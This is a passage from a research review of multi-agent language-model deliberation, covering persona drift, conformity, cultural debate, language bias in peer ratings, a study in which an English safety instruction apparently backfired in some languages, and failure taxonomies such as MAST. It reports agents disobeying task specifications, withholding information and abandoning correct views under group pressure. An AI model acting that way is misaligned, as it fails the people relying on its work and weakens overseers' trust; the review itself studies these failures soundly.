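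The failures also changed the overall distribution of values. At the start, 19.8% of personas were balanced on both dimensions, but by the end the judge rated only 6.6% to 13.0% as balanced, depending on the model. The share that was both traditional and survival-oriented grew from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%. Part of this shift may come from the topics, since an agent that discusses unemployment benefits or the retirement age will talk about economic security. The shift still matters to anyone who uses such agents to study a population, because it leaves people with moderate views underrepresented.

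### Whether discussion makes agents more alike

Xu and colleagues also let the agents in six uniform panels see one another's survey answers before answering again. All six panels lost diversity, by an average of 1.27 points, while alignment generally rose by a smaller amount. No panel regained its original diversity after four more rounds. The loss is small compared with the 15 points that already separated the average uniform panel from the human figure.

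This result seems to conflict with the low drift that Atif and colleagues found, possibly because the two measures detect different changes. Xu and colleagues' score falls if agents move one step closer together on a few of the 223 questions. The judge in Atif and colleagues' experiment would record a change only if an agent moved to a different category. Atif and colleagues also restated each agent's values in every prompt, whereas Xu and colleagues showed each agent the other agents' previous answers but not its own.

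Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had groups of six agents with South Korean personas debate policy questions for three rounds, with three agents starting on each side. Without a reminder of their starting positions, about half of the agents changed sides. A one-line reminder sharply reduced these changes in all six models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol.

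Jang and colleagues also ran a control that the other two experiments lack, in which each agent wrote the same number of contributions but saw only its own. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same average split as in the debates. Other agents had some influence, mostly on the one question that divided the personas from the start. Someone reading only the debate transcripts would not have seen how little the exchange mattered, because the agents answered one another's points and became more responsive in each round.

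The groups' final positions also had little to do with public opinion. On six of seven questions, groups finished close together whether they started unanimously for a position, unanimously against it or evenly split. On five of the seven, the public's actual split lay outside the range of these final positions. The agents seem to have drifted towards the model's default position.

Without a similar control, the 1.27-point loss can't be attributed entirely to the influence of other agents, but conformity probably contributes. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024) compared the private answers of agents with national personas before and after they discussed international relations. Group decisions reflected diverse perspectives more often after discussion, but conformity and unstable personas reduced the benefit.

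### Comparison with citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together members of the public to discuss a policy question and recommend what to do. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, compares groups of five AI agents with citizens' assemblies on the same 12 topics. The agents' contributions scored about as well as human ones for qualities such as respect and justification (2.94 and 2.98 out of 4). But the agents' views were much less diverse, scoring 6.5 compared with 18.8 for people.

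Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the figures before and after discussion, with 660 AI discussions for each set of instructions:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 |
| Agents told only to deliberate | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |
| Agents given detailed advice on deliberating | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |

The agents' views spread out slightly, whereas Xu and colleagues' agents became more alike. The detailed advice's warning against premature consensus can't explain this difference, because views spread out even more without the advice.

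The starting positions are a better explanation. Xu and colleagues gave every agent a different nationality. The agents in the assembly experiment had no personas, identical prompts, and minimal randomness in text generation. They began with nearly the same views, so they had little diversity to lose, and the discussion gave each of them a different contribution to defend. Their small increase in diversity is therefore little evidence of whether discussion erases cultural differences, since they had none at the start.

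The numbers aren't comparable either. Both experiments average the distances between pairs of answer lists, but Flechtner first rescales each question by how much its answers vary and doesn't divide by the largest possible distance, so a score of 6.5 on this scale can't be compared with 28.8 on the other. The human figures also measure different things, since the assembly figure compares individual people and the survey figure compares the most common answers of whole countries.

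Flechtner also tested personas in a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics. For each topic, an algorithm sorted the human participants into five clusters by their opinions, and a model wrote a persona for each cluster. Diversity before discussion rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level.

Agents also misrepresent a group when their views vary more than its members' views do. On one topic, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, and each cluster got one agent, so three of the five agents represented only 5 of the 29 participants. Each persona also described the five opinions on which its cluster differed most from the average, which probably exaggerated the differences between clusters.

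**Reasoning together.** The assembly experiment also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed to measure whether people connect their reasons to their conclusions in a similar way. For each pair of participants, it compares how strongly their ratings of various considerations correlate with how strongly their rankings of policies correlate. The index is

1 − 2 × (average difference between the two correlations).

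If two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.5, the difference is 0.1 and the pair scores 0.8. People who disagree about both the considerations and the policies can still score highly, so the index doesn't reward consensus.

Human assemblies raised their score by 0.099 on average, while agents with detailed instructions gained about 0.029. The agents' scores fell on some ethically difficult topics, such as a city's policy on begging. In the persona pilot, the score did not improve. Adding varied opinions evidently didn't make the agents better at connecting those opinions.

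### Debate as a remedy for cultural bias

The most favourable evidence for discussion comes from questions about culture that have accepted answers. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The models had to say whether a character's behaviour followed the local norm, broke it or did neither. Two small models answered, exchanged feedback and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, decided.

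Averaged over 21 pairs of models, debate reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with about 67% for a single small model. Ki and colleagues also measured parity, which is the accuracy for one group of countries divided by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, so a score of 1 means a method is equally accurate for both. Average parity rose from 0.960 to 0.972, and for African and Islamic countries it rose from 0.937 to 0.952.

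These gains look smaller when compared with the control arms. A small model that reconsidered its answer alone reached about 69% accuracy and a parity of 0.969, so debate added only 0.003 to parity. The debating agents averaged about 72% accuracy before the larger model intervened. The larger model scored 79.2% by itself, better than the average debate it helped to decide. Debate helped small models, but someone who could run the larger model would usually have done better to ask it directly. The best pairs were an exception, with accuracy slightly above the larger model's and a parity of up to 0.994.

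The task also differs from representing a culture, because the agents had no personas and each prompt stated the relevant norm. Stating the norm raised the small models' accuracy from 49% to 67%, about twice the gain from the whole debate procedure. The agents mostly had to apply a given rule to a story, and in that kind of problem one agent can point out another's mistake.

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested cultural personas in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*. They wrote 100 everyday questions on topics such as food, festivals and manners, and counted an answer as successful if it didn't favour any one culture. Five agents each answered from one perspective (Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern or South Asian). They then read one another's answers and revised their own to find common ground while keeping their differences. A model combined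 the results. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's English answers that judges considered unbiased.

| Method | Average of eight judge models | Vote of judges with cultural personas |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 47.6% | 69.0% |
| Ordinary debate | 39.5% | 59.0% |
| Debate with cultural personas | 57.6% | 86.0% |

Ordinary debate did worse than no debate, so discussion alone did not solve the problem. In a further test, removing the personas lowered the success rate from 80% to 59%, and removing the instruction to find common ground lowered it to 61%. Adding a third round of discussion lowered it to 64%, and Tan and colleagues suggest that too much revision removed cultural detail.

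For the same set of answers from the cultural debate, one judge rated 11% as unbiased and another rated 99%. The ranking of methods is more informative than any single percentage, but even the ranking assumes that neutrality is the goal. An answer that says families everywhere share a festive meal favours no culture, but it also tells the reader little about any of them. Tan and colleagues found that their method's answers contained more distinct content words for their length than the other methods' answers, which suggests but doesn't prove that they weren't generic in this way.

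### Order effects on moral questions

When agents take turns speaking, the order can affect whose view prevails. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, tested this with 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to agree on who was at fault, answering either simultaneously or one after another.

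When GPT and Claude answered simultaneously, they gave the same verdict in the first round on 66% of the conflicts. When Claude answered first, first-round agreement rose to nearly 90%, and when GPT answered first, it fell to about 40%. GPT tended to adopt the verdict it had just read, while Claude agreed with GPT less often after reading GPT's verdict than when they answered simultaneously.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated how hearing a verdict earlier in the same round affects an agent's odds of giving the same one. Each time GPT heard a verdict, its odds of giving that verdict were multiplied by 8.7. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.05 for Claude. If GPT would otherwise choose a verdict 20% of the time, hearing it once would raise that probability to 68%. For Claude, the probability would rise only to 21%.

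When the models answered simultaneously, GPT changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of discussions, compared with 28% to 41% for the other two models, so a test with only simultaneous answers would have given the opposite impression of GPT. These models are now old, and the researchers ran each discussion only once. But with any model, if the agent for one country always speaks first, its view may prevail because of the speaking order. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by having agents speak in random order.

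### The objection that national personas are stereotypes

Some critics would reject assigning agents to represent cultures, because a nation doesn't have a single set of values for an agent to express. Tan and colleagues' African agent was a 30-year-old woman in Nairobi who worked in public health and valued community and respect for elders. Their Middle Eastern agent ran a small catering business in Amman. Each persona stood for hundreds of millions of people. Xu and colleagues asked their agents for typical values, so an agent that gave a stereotyped answer was following its instructions.

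A national persona summarises a whole country, and may suit some countries better than others. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) accounts for this by sorting ten countries into single-culture and multi-culture groups based on how ethnically divided they are. However, people of the same ethnicity can also hold very different values.

More detailed personas have not restored the variety found among real people. In Jang and colleagues' survey, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents who shared those traits. The personas did not reproduce the differences between groups either. When one group of real respondents favoured a position more than another group did, the personas differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51.

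Personal details may even make an agent less faithful to its stated values. When Atif and colleagues removed these details and left only the assigned values, the success rate rose to 71.0% for GPT-4o, 68.3% for Gemini and 39.0% for Gemma. The models may have answered as they expected a person of that religion, class or country to answer, ignoring the persona's assigned values. This test used only 82 personas, chosen to cover every combination of values evenly, so part of the increase could come from the different mix of personas.

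The objection is strongest when a panel is presented as representing a population. It is weaker when the agents only have to suggest considerations that a human reader might have missed, because an argument can be useful without being typical of anyone's views.

### What counts as distortion when no answer is correct

The experiments are based on different standards for a good discussion. Xu and colleagues treat a loss of diversity as a failure, while Flechtner sees diversity that persists as a sign that agents don't deliberate as people do. Tan and colleagues reward a final answer that favours no culture, which an agent can achieve by leaving out what makes its own culture distinctive.

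Growing agreement isn't a distortion in itself, because people in citizens' assemblies also move closer together. Their diversity fell by about 6%, while Xu and colleagues' panels lost 1.27 points, or about 4% of an average panel's score. The scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but these figures don't suggest that agents converge more than people do. The larger problem with the agents is that their views are too similar at the start.

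It is fairer to compare the agents with what the people they represent would have said after discussing the same question. Jang and colleagues made this comparison using a South Korean assembly that debated in 2017 whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They created agents from the records of 498 respondents and put them through a similar process. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

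Such records exist for few questions. Without them, an experimenter can still check whether each agent's first answers match recent survey data, including the spread of opinion within each country. The next step is to compare the discussion with a run in which agents reconsider alone, and to examine the reasons for any change. If an agent gives up its culture's view after reading a relevant argument, the discussion may have worked as intended. If it gives up that view just as often when reconsidering alone, the change reflects the model rather than the culture.

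## Agents that work in different languages

An agent can work in Greek without being told to represent Greek people, perhaps because the user wrote in Greek or the documents it found are in Greek. Language can therefore distort a discussion even when no agent has a cultural persona. The model may reason less well in Greek, and the other agents may misread or undervalue what it writes.

### One model in several languages

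*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gave seven copies of one model different roles, such as doctor, lawyer and historian, and had them answer exam questions together. Accuracy was 75.0% when all the agents communicated in English and 67.5% when each worked in a different language, such as Mandarin, Greek, Turkish, Quechua or isiZulu.

The paper's main text doesn't give the number of questions, which matters for a drop of this size. If the two conditions were independent samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points with 200 questions each and about 4 points with 1,000 each.

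The drop also has two possible causes, and the researchers acknowledge that their design doesn't separate them. The agents may have worked together less well, or each may have understood the questions less well in its assigned language. In the second case, a vote without discussion would have produced worse results too.

Other tests in the paper make it plausible that the individual models are weak in some languages. Across about 200 languages, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rarely refused a task but often produced poor translations or code that didn't work. Asking a model which languages it supports isn't a very reliable check either, since Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from 1 to 183, depending on the wording of the question.

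### How ratings decide which answers survive

Before discussing a question, each agent in this experiment scored the others' first answers, and the scores determined which agents took part in the discussion. Agents working in Quechua and isiZulu received much lower scores from nearly all the others, whatever the task. Greek-speaking and Turkish-speaking agents scored each other about one standard deviation below agents using Western European languages.

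Suppose that in the party example, Agent A correctly answers 10 in Quechua, while B and C answer 8 in English. On content alone, A would average 4.0 out of 5 and the others 3.5. If the raters take off a point for the use of Quechua, A drops to 3.0, and only B and C go on to the discussion. The user then sees two agents agree on the wrong answer.

The experiment doesn't show that the raters were unfair, because the answers in Quechua and isiZulu may have been worse. Mukherjee and colleagues call the patterns anecdotal and accept that limited fluency may explain some of them. The Greek and Turkish scores are also ambiguous. English is the only clearly Western European language among the nine the paper lists, and the English answers may have been better than the Greek and Turkish ones. Greek-speaking agents would show a specific bias against Turkish only if they marked Turkish answers down more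 than other agents do.

### Ratings of identical content

Two other studies kept the content the same and changed only the language. They found biases in opposite directions.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had models score the same professionally translated answers in 23 languages, one answer at a time. Answers in languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. On a 1-to-5 scale, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom.

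Such a bias can go unnoticed if a test only checks whether a judge prefers the better of two answers in the same language. One scoring model preferred the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when every answer above a fixed score was accepted, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount reduced such gaps by 61% on average.

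Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, instead had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. They measured the preference for English as

accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right.

A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a preference of 20 points, and an impartial judge would score zero. Most judges preferred English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still preferred English and others preferred that language. The judges also tended to prefer text they found easier to predict, but that tendency explained only part of the language bias.

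The difference in format may explain the opposite results. A judge that sees only a Hindi answer may grade it more leniently, while one that sees Hindi beside English may trust the English more. But format can't be the whole explanation, because *Fairness or Fluency?* also cites earlier studies in which judges scored answers one at a time and still favoured widely used languages. Developers therefore can't assume they know which languages a panel will favour.

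### A safety instruction in 16 languages

Language may also change how agents respond to a safety instruction. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, scripted events put growing pressure on the agents, including sexual coercion and punishment of those who resisted. All agents in a group spoke the same language.

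Fukui varied how many agents received a safety instruction of about 200 tokens. The instruction was to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive situations, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under social pressure. It was in English whatever language the agents used.

The main measure was an index of group dysfunction:

z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech).

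Each z is how many standard deviations a group's rate is above the average. Software counted sexual and protective keywords and treated text in parentheses or between asterisks as private thoughts.

In the first study, which used Llama 3.3 70B, giving the instruction to all ten agents lowered the average index in English from 1.27 to −1.22. In Japanese, it raised the index from −0.52 to 1.00, a reversal that Fukui calls alignment backfire. A second study with the same model covered 16 languages in 1,174 runs. The table shows how the index changed when all the agents received the instruction.

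| Index rose | Change | Index fell | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +1.87 | English | −2.49 |
| Italian | +1.52 | Russian | −1.83 |
| French | +1.23 | Turkish | −1.64 |
| Japanese | +0.77 | Swedish | −0.72 |
| Arabic | +0.69 | German | −0.58 |
| Thai | +0.31 | Polish | −0.47 |
| Chinese | +0.28 | Spanish | −0.39 |
| Korean | +0.15 | Portuguese | −0.32 |

The sizes of these changes may not be comparable. The English figure equals the difference between the two averages in the first study, but the Japanese figure equals the standardised effect size in the Japanese study, where the difference between the averages was 1.52.

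The evidence for a reversal in eight languages is also weak. Fukui sorted the languages into two sets by whether the index rose or fell, so the sets were bound to differ. In an analysis that covered groups of agents where only some were instructed, the index fell clearly in one set of languages but showed no significant trend in the other. The instruction may have had no effect in several of the eight languages.

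Private thoughts were the only component that changed significantly more in one set of languages than in the other. A private thought such as "(This is wrong, but I'm afraid to say so)" raises the index even if no agent in the group has behaved worse. This difference therefore doesn't show that the instruction made agents more harmful in half of the languages.

### Translation, competence or culture

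Fukui's design doesn't fully separate language from translation quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the characters, events and keyword lists, and no native speaker reviewed the translations. Keyword lists can also fail in language-specific ways. A separate measure compared how often agents referred to the group and to individuals. The software counted the Japanese word *minasan* ("everyone") as an individual because it ends in the honorific *-san*. Correcting this raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio of group to individual references from 1.4 to 1,555.

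The English instruction is another possible cause, because it matched the language of the conversation only in the English runs. Fukui acknowledges that this mismatch could explain the Japanese result. It can't explain the whole split, because the index fell in seven other languages with the same mismatch.

Differences in competence are harder to rule out. Dividing the languages by the amount of available training text matched Fukui's grouping for only 10 of the 16, little better than chance. But the amount of text is only a rough guide to how well Llama understood the instruction and the events in each language.

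Fukui offers a cultural explanation for the reversal. In Japanese, about 89% of protective statements appealed to group harmony, with or without the instruction, compared with 41% in English. A remark like "let's all support each other" sounds protective but leaves the coercion unchallenged. However, the instruction didn't raise GPT-4o-mini's index, even though 96% of that model's protective statements in Japanese made such appeals. It didn't raise Qwen3-Next-80B's index either, so only one of the three models showed the reversal in Japanese.

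National measures of culture add little support for the cultural explanation, which remains only a suggestion. Individualism didn't predict where the index would rise, and the three largest increases were in Dutch, Italian and French, the languages of fairly individualist countries. Fukui found a correlation of 0.47 with power distance, a measure of how readily people in a country accept unequal power, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). That correlation was also with a different index, which rises when agents express both more protective speech and more private thoughts.

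### Bargaining and debate

Language effects also depend on the task. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games between older OpenAI and Anthropic models in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one game, an agent proposes how to divide a sum, and both agents get nothing if the other refuses. The acceptance rate was 93.1% in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. In a resource-exchange game, agents traded more in all three Indian languages than in English, but their final payoffs hardly differed.

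The English agents received no instruction about language, while the others were told to speak and bargain only in the assigned language and to "negotiate accordingly". That wording may have caused part of the difference from English. Comparisons among the three Indian languages avoid this problem. Of these, the Punjabi agents made the lowest opening offers (38.0 out of 100, compared with 43.2 in Gujarati and 45.1 in Hindi). Sinha and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence of how real speakers of these languages negotiate.

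*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) compared games with and without communication between agents, using GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The effect of communication varied with the language, the agents' personalities and the game.

Language differences also appear in newer models. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debate 71 motions in six languages, with the same roles and speaking order in each. Lai measured how closely each argument resembled the most similar earlier one in the same debate. Only the Chinese debates were consistently more repetitive than the English ones, by 0.047 on the main similarity scale. Asking agents for new arguments reduced repetition in every language but didn't significantly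 narrow this gap.

Most of the gap came from the language of the text rather than the arguments. The gap shrank to 0.009 after Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and scored them again. It was 0.014 when Lai compared these translations with English debates that had been translated out of English and back. The study didn't test peer ratings or safety instructions, so it doesn't show whether the results of Mukherjee and colleagues and of Fukui hold for newer models.

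### A matched-translation test

A fair test has to separate how well an agent works in a language from how other agents react to that language. The experimenter starts with an all-English panel and changes one agent's language at a time, giving each agent a turn. Translating that agent's messages lets the experimenter vary the language it works in separately from the language the others read. Bilingual reviewers check that each translation keeps the meaning, the strength of the argument and any mistakes. The accuracies in this example are invented.

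| Agent works in | Others read its message in | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 75% |
| English | Quechua | 72% |
| Quechua | English | 70% |
| Quechua | Quechua | 66% |

The second row has the same content as the first, so the 3-point drop comes from how the other agents handle a message in Quechua. The third row isolates the effect of the agent's own work, which is a 5-point drop. The last row is 9 points below the first, so combining the two lowers the score by one further point. To check whether translation itself lowers the score, the experimenter can translate some English messages into Quechua and back, and see whether the panel does worse with them.

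Testing whether ratings depend on language requires a separate comparison, in which each rater scores the same arguments in different languages. The arguments should include both good and bad ones, because a rater might be lenient towards bad arguments in one language without overrating good ones. Raters should score arguments both one at a time and side by side, since the two formats can produce different biases.

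Comparing raters would also settle the Greek and Turkish case. If Greek-speaking agents score the Turkish version of an argument 0.8 points below the English one, and agents working in other languages score it 0.6 points below, then 0.6 points of the penalty are common to all raters and only 0.2 are specific to Greek-speaking ones. The experimenter should also record how often right answers in each language fail to reach the discussion, because a small penalty matters most when agents compete for a few places in it.

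For safety instructions, the experimenter can vary the language of the instruction and the language of the conversation in the same way. Fukui's studies didn't include a Japanese version of the safety instruction, so they can't show whether the reversal depended on mixing two languages. Native speakers who don't know which groups received the instruction should judge what the agents did, because a change in writing style can alter keyword counts even when behaviour stays the same.

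## Taxonomies built from failed transcripts

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually looked for a failure they already suspected. Other researchers start from transcripts, the full records of what agents wrote and did, and sort the failures they find into classes. The result is a taxonomy, an ordered set of defined failure classes that people or models can use to label new transcripts.

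### MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built the best-known example, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Six experts read 150 transcripts from five systems that mostly wrote programs or solved mathematics problems. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Using a social science method called grounded theory, the experts started without a list of failures. They described each problem they saw, compared it with earlier ones and grouped similar problems until further reading produced no new kinds.

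Three annotators then tested the definitions by separately labelling the same five transcripts. They discussed every disagreement and added, reworded, merged or dropped definitions. After three such rounds, they had 14 failure modes in three categories. An AI model labelled 1,642 transcripts from seven systems, and the table shows how often each mode occurred in them.

| Category | Failure mode | Share |
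|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying a role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
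| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of all labels, not of transcripts. They also depend on which systems supplied the transcripts, because different systems typically failed in different ways. AppWorld, for example, often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps. Three of the seven systems supplied 83% of the transcripts, while three others supplied only 30 each.

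MAST separates the two ways a group can miss a fact that only one member holds. An agent that never states the fact is withholding information, and agents that hear it and carry on regardless are ignoring another agent's input. These modes account for less than 3% of the labels, but that is weak evidence of how often they occur in deliberating panels, because few of the labelled systems were designed for open discussion. Some common MAST modes hardly apply to a panel. If a discussion always ends after two rounds, for instance, its agents don't need to recognise when to stop.

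### How far annotators agree

A taxonomy is only useful if different people give the same transcript the same labels. Cemri and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The CAPA score for model similarity has the same form.

Suppose two annotators each mark a failure mode as present in 10% of transcripts. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of transcripts. If they actually agree on 97.8%, κ is (0.978 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.88.

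MAST's annotators reached an average κ of 0.88 in their final rounds. This is high, but it comes from at most 15 transcripts, and the annotators had spent about ten hours settling disagreements over the definitions. With the definitions fixed, κ was 0.79 on transcripts from two new systems, which is a better guide to how well the labels work on new material.

The AI labeller, OpenAI's o1, matched the experts on 94% of marks, with a κ of 0.77. High percentage agreement is easy to reach here because most modes are absent from most transcripts. The labeller's error rates imply that a program that never reported a failure would have matched the experts on about 84% of marks. The labeller missed 23% of the failures the experts marked. Without example transcripts in its prompt, its κ fell to 0.58.

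Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found lower agreement with a simpler scheme. They consolidated six MAST modes into four categories: breaking a task constraint, repeating steps or stalling, leaving a problem unresolved, and acting inconsistently with a plan or its results. Three trained annotators separately labelled 536 failed attempts at web tasks. For the main category of each failure, κ was 0.62. (They used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.)

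Merging modes therefore doesn't guarantee agreement. Annotators had the most trouble with repetition and stalling (κ = 0.37) because they had to judge whether a repeated action was pointless or a reasonable second attempt. The transcripts and procedures differed too much to attribute the whole gap between 0.88 and 0.62 to the categories.

Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that their labels are right. Any two of Luan and colleagues' annotators chose the same main category 90% of the time. With a κ of 0.62, that implies 73% agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement can be that high only if at least 73% of their main labels were the same category. A fourth annotator then reviewed every case, and no category exceeds 38% of the final labels. The reviewer must have differed from a typical annotator on at least a third of the main labels. Either the three annotators shared a misreading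 or the reviewer applied the definitions differently.

AI labellers are also inconsistent. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that several AI judges given the same final answer and correct solution disagreed about the detailed reasons for a failure. Pitre and colleagues had a model check 304 discussions for premature consensus (agreement before the agents have examined the evidence), then repeated the check with nearly identical definitions. The two runs agreed on 81% of discussions (κ = 0.62).

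### A taxonomy built for deliberation

MAST has no category for how a group reaches agreement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting failures that fit MAST poorly. In one, pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view, a failure that matched only the broad idea of a communication breakdown. In another, the agents converged on a midpoint, which fitted no single MAST mode.

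Pitre and colleagues' taxonomy covers such cases. They ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine, ethics and programming, usually with three, five or seven agents and up to five rounds. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers kept the 3,211 failures that had lasted more than one round and processed them in several steps:

1. GPT-5.4-nano turns each transcript into an evidence card, which records how each agent's answer changed, what went wrong in each round and why the discussion failed.
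2. The same model writes three to eight short tags for the card, each with evidence from the transcript.
3. It assigns each tag to one of six broad categories that the researchers chose in advance, or leaves it unmapped. Software merges tags that are nearly identical.
4. Within each category, the model proposes five or six labels from a sample of 50 tags, and the researchers remove redundant ones by hand.
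5. Software groups the unmapped tags by similarity of meaning. GPT-4.1-mini then decides whether each group fits an existing label, needs a new one or is too mixed to use.
6. The researchers divide any label with more than 600 distinct tags into subtypes in the same way, and repeat the process until no label is too large.

Suppose Agent B in the party example gives up the right answer, 10, after seeing that the others answered 8. The card might record that B switched in the second round without checking the food charge. A suitable tag would be "agreed without checking", in the consensus category. The label would be premature consensus, and the subtype would be "social convergence without verification".

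The paper gives conflicting label counts. According to the main text, the taxonomy has 24 labels and 11 finer ones, while an appendix gives 11 and 26. The full list of definitions contains 26 labels, three of which have a total of 11 subtypes.

To validate the taxonomy, Pitre and colleagues had three annotators review each of 200 failed transcripts. The annotators first described the errors without seeing the labels. Of these errors, 98.1% fitted one of the six categories and 93.4% fitted a specific label. When the annotators then used the taxonomy, their choices had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.82 for categories and 0.73 for specific labels, where 1 means identical sets.

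These overlaps aren't comparable with MAST's κ because the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement. The recovery category, which covers failures to correct an error, applies to 94.9% of the failed transcripts, so annotators who marked it every time without reading would agree perfectly on it and usually be right.

The labels did not come from the transcripts alone. The prompt for writing tags included examples such as "premature consensus", "answer drift" and "failed recovery", and all three ideas appear in the finished taxonomy. The annotators' own descriptions are therefore important evidence, because they show that people notice much the same kinds of error without being given examples.

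The frequencies may not apply to current systems. The panels used open-weight models such as Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and gpt-oss-120B, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. MAST's transcripts come mainly from models that are no newer, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The same errors in successful runs

An error that appears in most failures may be just as common in successes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. They checked incorrectly in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones. Repetition was therefore a weak predictor of failure, although it is the most common failure mode in MAST's own data.

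Pitre and colleagues made a similar comparison with their 500 successful discussions, 91.2% of which also contained errors. The last two rows of the table are specific labels within the recovery and consensus categories. Persistent wrong framing means that agents keep a mistaken interpretation even after a correction or a better one appears. The failed discussions exclude programming tasks.

| Error | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
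|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

If half of all discussions fail, a discussion with persistent wrong framing has a 60 / (60 + 8) = 88% chance of having failed. The chance is 78% with premature consensus and 50% with a reasoning error, so knowing about the reasoning error doesn't help predict failure.

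The larger gaps are probably exaggerated. For failed discussions, the researchers told the model writing the cards that the discussion had failed and asked it to explain why. For successful discussions, they concealed the outcome and allowed the model to report no errors. This difference also affected the communication category, which was more common in successes (34.6%) than in failures (18.4%). Pitre and colleagues attribute this mostly to minor problems that the model reported only under the prompt for successful discussions, so they interpret only large gaps.

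Some labels also partly restate the outcome. A recovery failure is defined as the group not finding or not keeping the better-supported answer. A group that ends with the right answer has usually done both, so this label was bound to be more common in failures. The definition of a reasoning error doesn't depend on how the discussion ends, so the equal rates of 35% are more informative and suggest that an early mistake often does no lasting harm.

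Studying only failures can make an improvement look harmful. When agents could retrieve documents, the failure rate on questions that require several linked facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Consensus errors made up a larger share of the failures, although fewer discussions contained one. For example, if that share rose from 80% to 95%, the share of all discussions that failed with a consensus error would still fall from about 60% to about 35%.

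### Majorities that recover and minorities that don't

Pitre and colleagues also compared the initial majority with the final answer in failed and successful discussions. The table shows percentages out of all discussions for each question type.

| Questions | Wrong majority corrected | Right majority collapsed | Wrong throughout | Right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 56.2% | 0.4% | 36.6% | 6.8% |
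| Ethics | 3.3% | 12.3% | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| All six sets | 20.7% | 3.6% | 40.6% | 35.0% |

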